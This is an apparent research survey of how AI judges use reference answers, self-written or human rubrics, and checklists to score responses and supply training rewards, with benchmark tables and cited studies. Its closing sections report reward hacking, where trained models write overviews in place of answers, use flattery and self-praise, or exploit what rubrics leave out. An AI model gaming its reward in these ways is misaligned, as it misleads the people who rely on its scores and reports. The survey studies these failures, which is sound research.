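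Some developers train judges to solve a problem before judging answers to it. RM-R1 does this for reasoning questions, and *S2J* (2025) describes a similar method for closing the "solve-to-judge gap", where a model can solve a problem but still misjudges answers to it. Closing the gap would make better use of the judge's problem-solving ability, but on problems it can't solve, the judge would still compare answers with its own wrong solution.

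### Rubrics the judge writes itself

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the criteria have to do more of the work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how well judges choose them. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse response is longer or better formatted. Experts wrote yes/no criteria for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven judges, none of them trained specifically for judging:

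| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 19 points higher with its own rubric than with none, but the others gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points. Even these gains may not come from the criteria, because when the judges had no rubric, they gave their verdicts without written reasoning.

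Giving the judges more computation at test time didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the judges to repeatedly revise their rubrics also changed little. But two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

One example suggests why. A user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human experts' rubric checks whether the response points out that the rate is missing and asks for it. The model's rubric checks the calculation, so it favours a response that assumes 3% over one that asks. The model can do the arithmetic, but its rubric applies a different standard from the experts', and sampling more rubrics from the same model mostly repeats that standard. Five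 methods of prompting models for rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'.

Judges still make some errors when given human-written rubrics. In one case, the criteria required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge found that neither response met the quarterback requirement, then chose the winner by counting how many criteria each response met.

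In a later test on the same pairs, self-written rubrics looked even weaker. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, found that five general judges averaged 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with their own, though some improved and others got worse. On three more general benchmarks, writing its own rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average from 87.0% to 78.5%. Evidently, a judge that already chooses well can do worse when it has to follow a poor rubric.

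Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap, but they used outside information. From 36,591 preference pairs, they learned a shared bank of criteria, which ones to use for each question, and how to weight them. GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% this way, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics. When they gave the selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so the wording of the criteria accounted for only part of the improvement. Their training pairs also came from one of the datasets that RubricBench draws on. They removed examples with overlapping text, but the method may still have benefited from learning the same annotators' tastes.

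Generated rubrics can also fall short of human ones in narrower fields. In *RubricRAG* (2026), generated rubrics for medical questions caught some of the general intent of doctors' rubrics but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions made its rubrics more like the human ones. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports that replacing human rubrics with generated ones doesn't reliably preserve accuracy in scoring short exam answers.

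Specialised judges had no clear advantage on RubricBench. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which learned to write its own criteria and solutions, scored 44.6%. It never had supplied references, so depending on them can't explain its low score. FARE-20B, which was trained both with and without references, scored 54.5%. Its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 55.3% without any judge training in Sun and colleagues' test, though the prompts may have differed.

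Rubric-ARM, which trains its rubric generator and judge together, scored 48.6%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% when Sun and colleagues gave it Rubric-ARM's rubrics, 55.2% with no rubric, and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. So on these pairs, training a separate rubric writer on outcome rewards didn't produce rubrics that helped a judge it hadn't trained with.

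## What happens when these judges supply the reward

A judge that has only learned to compare answers with a reference may still supply good rewards. On the egg question, the model in training doesn't see the reference, so it still has to multiply to earn the reward, even if the judge only checks for 79. The judge's weakness at solving problems does little harm as long as every training question comes with a good reference, as it did when FARE supplied rewards.

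Four studies test rewards from AI judges, mainly on open-ended tasks. The judges are models with no special training in judging, and those given a reference answer or rubric have it for every response they score. The studies can therefore measure how much a reference answer or rubric improves the model trained on the rewards, but not how the rewards change when a judge trained with references scores without them.

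### A model that judges its own answers

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers using references from a stronger model. Their main prompt, RefEval, instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. Another prompt, RefMatch, has the judge decide which answer is more similar to the reference.

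Across 11 open models and five sets of human preferences, judges were right 79.1% of the time with RefEval, 77.7% with RefMatch, and 73.7% with a similar prompt without a reference. With two older prompts that gave less guidance on using the reference, they were right 74.0% and 74.8% of the time.

For training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to reproduce these answers. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction and compared all ten pairs using RefEval. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a numerical reward:

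log-ratio = log(probability of the answer now / probability before DPO)

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the best answer − log-ratio of the worst))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Lowering the loss makes the best answer more probable relative to the worst. The table shows how well each trained model did against GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH), as judged by another model.

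| Training | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Plus DPO, word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Plus DPO, own verdicts without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Plus DPO, own verdicts with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Plus DPO, ArmoRM (a trained reward model) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

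Giving the judge a reference added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. With a reference, self-judging did about as well as ArmoRM or slightly better. But DPO achieved 70% to 87% of its gain without a reference in the judge's prompt, and the smallest difference, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. The reference-free judge had also been fine-tuned to write the reference answers, so the experiment may understate the advantage of a judge with references over one that has never seen them.

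### Which judges and references benefit

References help weak judges most. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a reference raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B was slightly less accurate with a reference.

Better references may still help strong judges. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o scored 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with references it had written, and 88.4% after an expert had edited some of them. However, the expert edited only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits were unlikely to lower its score.

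The reference doesn't have to come from a frontier model. References written by Tulu-2-7B raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a judge of the same size, by 2.1 points, but raised Llama-3.1-70B's by only 0.2.

The effect of weaker references on training is less clear. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, the benefit of showing them to the Llama judge fell from 5.6 to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but rose from 4.9 to 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard benefit rose mostly because DPO did poorly when the judge had no reference, adding only one point to the score. The new references also replaced the fine-tuning data, so the experiment changed both the judge's references and thepre-DPO training.

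A reference can also be too good. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a model earned rewards when its writing compared well with a fixed reference. References the model had written itself soon became too easy to beat, while the best available ones made rewards so rare early on that training became unstable. RefEval avoids this problem by using the reference to choose between two new answers, one of which always wins.

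### Rubrics written from a reference

A developer can also show the reference to the rubric writer instead of the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave o3-mini a reference answer for each of about 3,500 health questions and had it write 7 to 20 criteria per question. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubric to score each response from 1 to 10, and this score was the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They tested the trained model on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

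| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |
| Rubric written with the reference | 35.9 |

Even the weakest rubric version scored 0.3 points higher than scoring directly against the reference, a difference Gunjal and colleagues describe as significant. But a run that appears to have the same set-up as their best one scored 37.2% elsewhere in their results, so gaps of about a point mean little. It is safer to conclude that a reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and that a rubric written from the reference added 12. The choice of rubric writer made less difference. Without a reference, rubrics from six writers, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1% and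 34.2%.

These rubrics often contain the answer. In one example about severe acidosis, an essential criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, the dose in the reference answer. The judge only has to look for that dose, so the rubrics' success doesn't show that the judge worked anything out itself.

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) derives its grading criteria from the model's own responses, without an outside reference. The model in training writes eight responses to each question. A frozen copy of the starting model merges them into one, then turns the merged response into at least five yes/no criteria. GPT-4o checks each of the eight responses against these criteria, and the reward for a response is the share of criteria it meets.

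This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's HealthBench score from 0.29 to 0.38. Training with rubrics written from the question alone raised it to 0.34. The standard errors are 0.01, but they cover only variation between test questions, not between training runs.

At the start of training, the merged responses scored 0.32, only a little better than the responses they helped to grade. The trained model did better than the merged responses, so a reference doesn't have to be as good as the model it helps to train.

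Jayalath and colleagues also tried a much simpler reward, in which GPT-4o decided whether a response was equivalent to the merged one:

| Reward | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Equivalence to the merged response | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Rubric from the merged response | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Rubric written by doctors | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

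Rewarding equivalence to a reference answer made Llama much worse than before training. Jayalath and colleagues blame the coarse verdict. Two pieces of good health advice are seldom equivalent, and a strict yes or no gives no credit for getting most of the content right. The other two models still improved slightly with the same reward.

### Criteria with no reference answer

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used criteria written without a reference answer. For each of 130,000 instructions, smaller models produced responses of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. Qwen2.5-72B also scored new responses from 0 to 100 on each item, averaging 25 attempts. Short programs helped score items that code could check, such as whether a word appears. Viswanathan and colleagues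 then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting preferences with DPO.

They also ran the training with the same judge but no checklist. The first three tests measure how well a model follows instructions, and the other two measure general chat, with scores adjusted for length or style.

| Test | Before training | Judge without a checklist | Judge with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
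| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Without a checklist, the judge's rewards made the model worse on four of the five tests. This may be because the judge scored poorly. In one case, it gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of nonsense in several languages. The programs explain part of the checklist's advantage, but the model still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

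Viswanathan and colleagues' results also show that the more accurate judge isn't always the better source of rewards. Skywork, a trained reward model, picked the better response more often than the checklists did, for example on 98.1% of RewardBench's reasoning questions against 88.5%. Yet training with Skywork lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5, though it beat training with the checklists on both chat tests. The accuracy figures for judges with and without references therefore may not reliably predict how well those judges would train another model.

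### Imitating the reference

A model rewarded for resembling a reference may learn the reference's style as well as its content. Some methods are designed to encourage imitation. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), for example, the judge learns to tell reference answers from the model's own, and the model earns more reward when the judge assigns a higher probability that its answer is a reference.

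None of the four main studies measures whether the trained model's style moved towards the references. Shi and colleagues' benchmarks can't separate style from quality, because their judges are also language models and DeepSeek-V3 scores very well on them (84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard). A model could therefore score higher by sounding more like DeepSeek-V3. If the model did learn to imitate the references, much of that probably happened before the judge was involved, since fine-tuning on the references alone raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 25.0 to 53.9.

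Copying the reference's wording doesn't explain the gains from judging. Rewarding word overlap added only 2.5 points to Llama's AlpacaEval score, while the reference-guided judge added 19.2. Jayalath and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning Llama to reproduce the merged responses left it at 0.28, below the 0.38 it reached with rubric rewards.

Some evidence also suggests that rewards based on references don't make a model's answers more alike. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) measured how much five responses to the same prompt overlapped, with higher scores meaning more repetition. The score was 24.0 after training with rules drawn from references, 23.9 with an ordinary reward model and 23.7 for a standard instruction-tuned model. The score compares the responses only with each other, so they could still all have moved towards the reference's style.

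### Losing credit for being different

A good answer can lose reward because it differs from the reference. In one example from Jayalath and colleagues, a user asked for a formal hospital record and supplied notes on a stroke patient. The generated rubric required the record to list a statin and to state that the patient had no chest pain and no recent travel, but the notes mentioned none of these. The model-written reference had presumably made them up. A response that invented the same details would score higher on these criteria than one that kept to the notes.

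This is a single example, and none of the four studies measures how often a good response loses credit this way. Shi and colleagues found that references helped Qwen less on creative tasks, as one would expect if the judge was penalising good but unusual answers. But references still helped Llama considerably on those tasks. *DARL* (2026) tries to prevent the problem with a bonus for answers that differ from the reference within a set margin. The margin widens when the model is confident of producing answers consistent with the reference.

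### Learning to please the judge

The trained model can also find ways to earn reward without giving better answers. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early runs, it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they gave every checklist a criterion that required a direct answer. Jayalath and colleagues penalised health responses longer than 750 tokens for a similar reason. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise among the other tricks models learn.

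*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges gave less undeserved credit, but that a model could still exploit whatever the rubric left out. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the starting model's.

References may delay reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model to give empathetic replies, and hacking began after about 4,000 samples when the reward came from comparison with a reference, compared with 3,000 when it did not. The two rewards also differed in form. The first was the probability of beating the reference, and the second was a raw score.

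On maths questions, a reference answer can help keep a judge from rewarding wrong solutions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Comparing that with the known answer, 41, would have exposed the mistake. Rewards from this judge left a small model's accuracy flat, while rewards based on the correct labels raised it by 5.4 points.

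A capable judge can still provide useful rewards without a reference. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), rewards from a 27-billion-parameter judge that saw no reference answers raised a much smaller model's maths scores by 4 to 7 points in the best cases. On problems that the small model mostly failed, however, training with the judge's rewards worked less well than training with the answer key. The judge gave answers to these problems an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. These results come from a single training run per method.
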